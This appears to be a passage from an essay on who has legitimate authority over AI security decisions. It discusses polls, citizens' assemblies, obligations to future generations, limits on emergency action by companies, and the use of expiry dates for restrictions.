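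Americans also seem reluctant to concentrate this authority in Washington. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20 percent would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and only 16 percent would bar states from acting. Most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, which makes easy agreement less likely, but the respondents came from panels that people choose to join.

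None of these questions was about the choice between centralized and pluralistic security. Someone who wants "more regulation" could mean a licensing authority or a law that stops one company from becoming too powerful. Polls also measure acceptance, so they can show that a claimant lacks public trust but not who has the right to decide.

Citizens' assemblies try to get more considered answers by choosing members at random and giving them time, evidence and experts to question. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend several weekends developing recommendations on AI. The previous fall, Meta and Stanford University had brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Both exercises were advisory.

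Small assemblies measure public opinion imprecisely. With 60 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 13 percentage points, even if nobody declines to take part. Assemblies are more useful for learning which reasons persuade ordinary people after discussion. Organizers also strongly influence the result by choosing the questions and experts, so a company or government that wanted a particular answer could make it more likely.

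In a worldwide assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random, about 40 members would be American and 170 Chinese, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Such an assembly could have a better claim than any national government to speak for the people affected, but it would depend on the leading AI developers and states to carry out its decision.

### Deciding for future generations

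People who don't exist yet can't consent or vote. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that one generation therefore had no right to bind the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, so the living may fairly leave them some of the debt for improvements, and that expiry dates would make government unstable.

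Madison's reply is partly persuasive when applied to AI security. If a restriction prevented human extinction, future people could hardly complain that nobody had consulted them. By Raz's standard, the living may be able to act on reasons that future people will have. But every founder of a permanent regime could claim to serve future people, who can't yet dispute the claim.

The best protection is probably the ability to revise decisions, which Buchanan and Keohane treat as part of accountability. A constitution could make elections, term limits and courts very hard to abolish while leaving the security architecture easier to change. A later generation could use this freedom to dismantle a safeguard it still needed, but it will usually know more about the dangers it faces than people alive today.

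Both architectures can violate this principle, because a central authority with AI soldiers could outlast the generation that chose it, and so could a published model. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes. A similar office could at least require governments to explain which options an AI decision removes, though future people still couldn't choose who speaks for them.

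### When the only actor able to act has no authority

Suppose a company discovers that a rival's AI is about to release an engineered virus that would kill millions of people, and only the company's systems can stop it in time. No law allows the company to break into the rival's computers, and it can't reach any official who could give permission. It would be strange to insist that the company let those people die.

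The company may be justified in stopping this attack even if it has no right to rule. A passer-by can break down the door of a burning house to save the people inside, but doesn't gain the right to run the house. Likewise, stopping the attack wouldn't give the company a general right to inspect its rivals' computers. Buchanan and Keohane warn against the related mistake of "duty dumping," or assuming that an institution must do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it.

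Their standard leaves some room for emergencies. A flawed institution may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be grim enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. For an actor with no prior authority, the conditions should be at least as strict:

1. The danger is serious and imminent, and no legitimate body can act in time.
2. The actor does no more than is necessary to stop it.
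3. It hands over control as soon as a legitimate body can take over.
4. It gives that body the evidence and accepts the consequences if it was wrong.

The last condition gives an actor a reason to be honest with itself beforehand. But all four conditions are hard to enforce against someone powerful enough to ignore them. The Romans limited an emergency dictator's term to six months, and the limit mostly held for centuries, but in 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life. A company that had just shown it could disable every rival's AI would also be well placed to prolong the emergency.

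It is therefore better to decide before an emergency who may act in one. A legislature could do this with a law like the one the Center for American Progress proposes, as long as the law also specified what evidence officials need and how quickly a court must review their order. Anyone who had blocked such an arrangement would have a weak excuse for later acting alone, as would a company whose own recklessness had caused the emergency.

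### Does doing nothing need a justification?

Leaving things alone raises a question of authority even though nobody is giving orders, because it determines who holds dangerous capabilities and who has to live with the risk. The people exposed to that risk have as much reason to ask for a justification as they would if a legislature had voted for the same result. The lawsuit's plaintiffs make a version of this point when they object to companies treating the development of unsafe products "as inevitable."

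Assigning a duty to everyone who could intervene, or "duty dumping", would be a mistake here too. A small country or minor developer may have little responsibility for the outcome. The frontrunners have more, because their releases, purchases and export rules help create the default. National governments have also taken on the job of protecting their people, so they owe the public an explanation if they decide not to choose between centralized and pluralistic security.

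A government can have good reasons to wait. The evidence might be too weak, or many small decisions might work better than one big one, as Lindblom and Ostrom would suggest. A government that waits for such a reason can publish it and say what would change its mind. If it never considers the question, nobody can tell whether waiting is still justified.

Provisional decisions need less authority than permanent ones if people can really reverse them, because opponents can still win the argument later and mistakes do harm for a shorter time. An executive might reasonably delay a dangerous model for a month on its own authority, but a ban lasting decades should require legislation, as well as foreign governments' agreement if it is to bind their citizens.

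But calling a decision provisional doesn't make it so. If officials renew a restriction with probability r each time it expires, the average number of terms it lasts is

1 / (1 − r)

If the probability of renewal, r, is 0.9 each time, a three-month restriction lasts an average of ten terms, or two and a half years. An expiry date is more useful if someone other than the officials who imposed the restriction must approve each renewal, and if each renewal requires a stronger case than the last.

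Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or taking over the world's military forces. These decisions need the strongest authority, including some form of agreement from people outside the country or company that makes them. No existing claimant can provide that alone. Until some institution can, the frontrunners have the best claim to make decisions that others can still undo.
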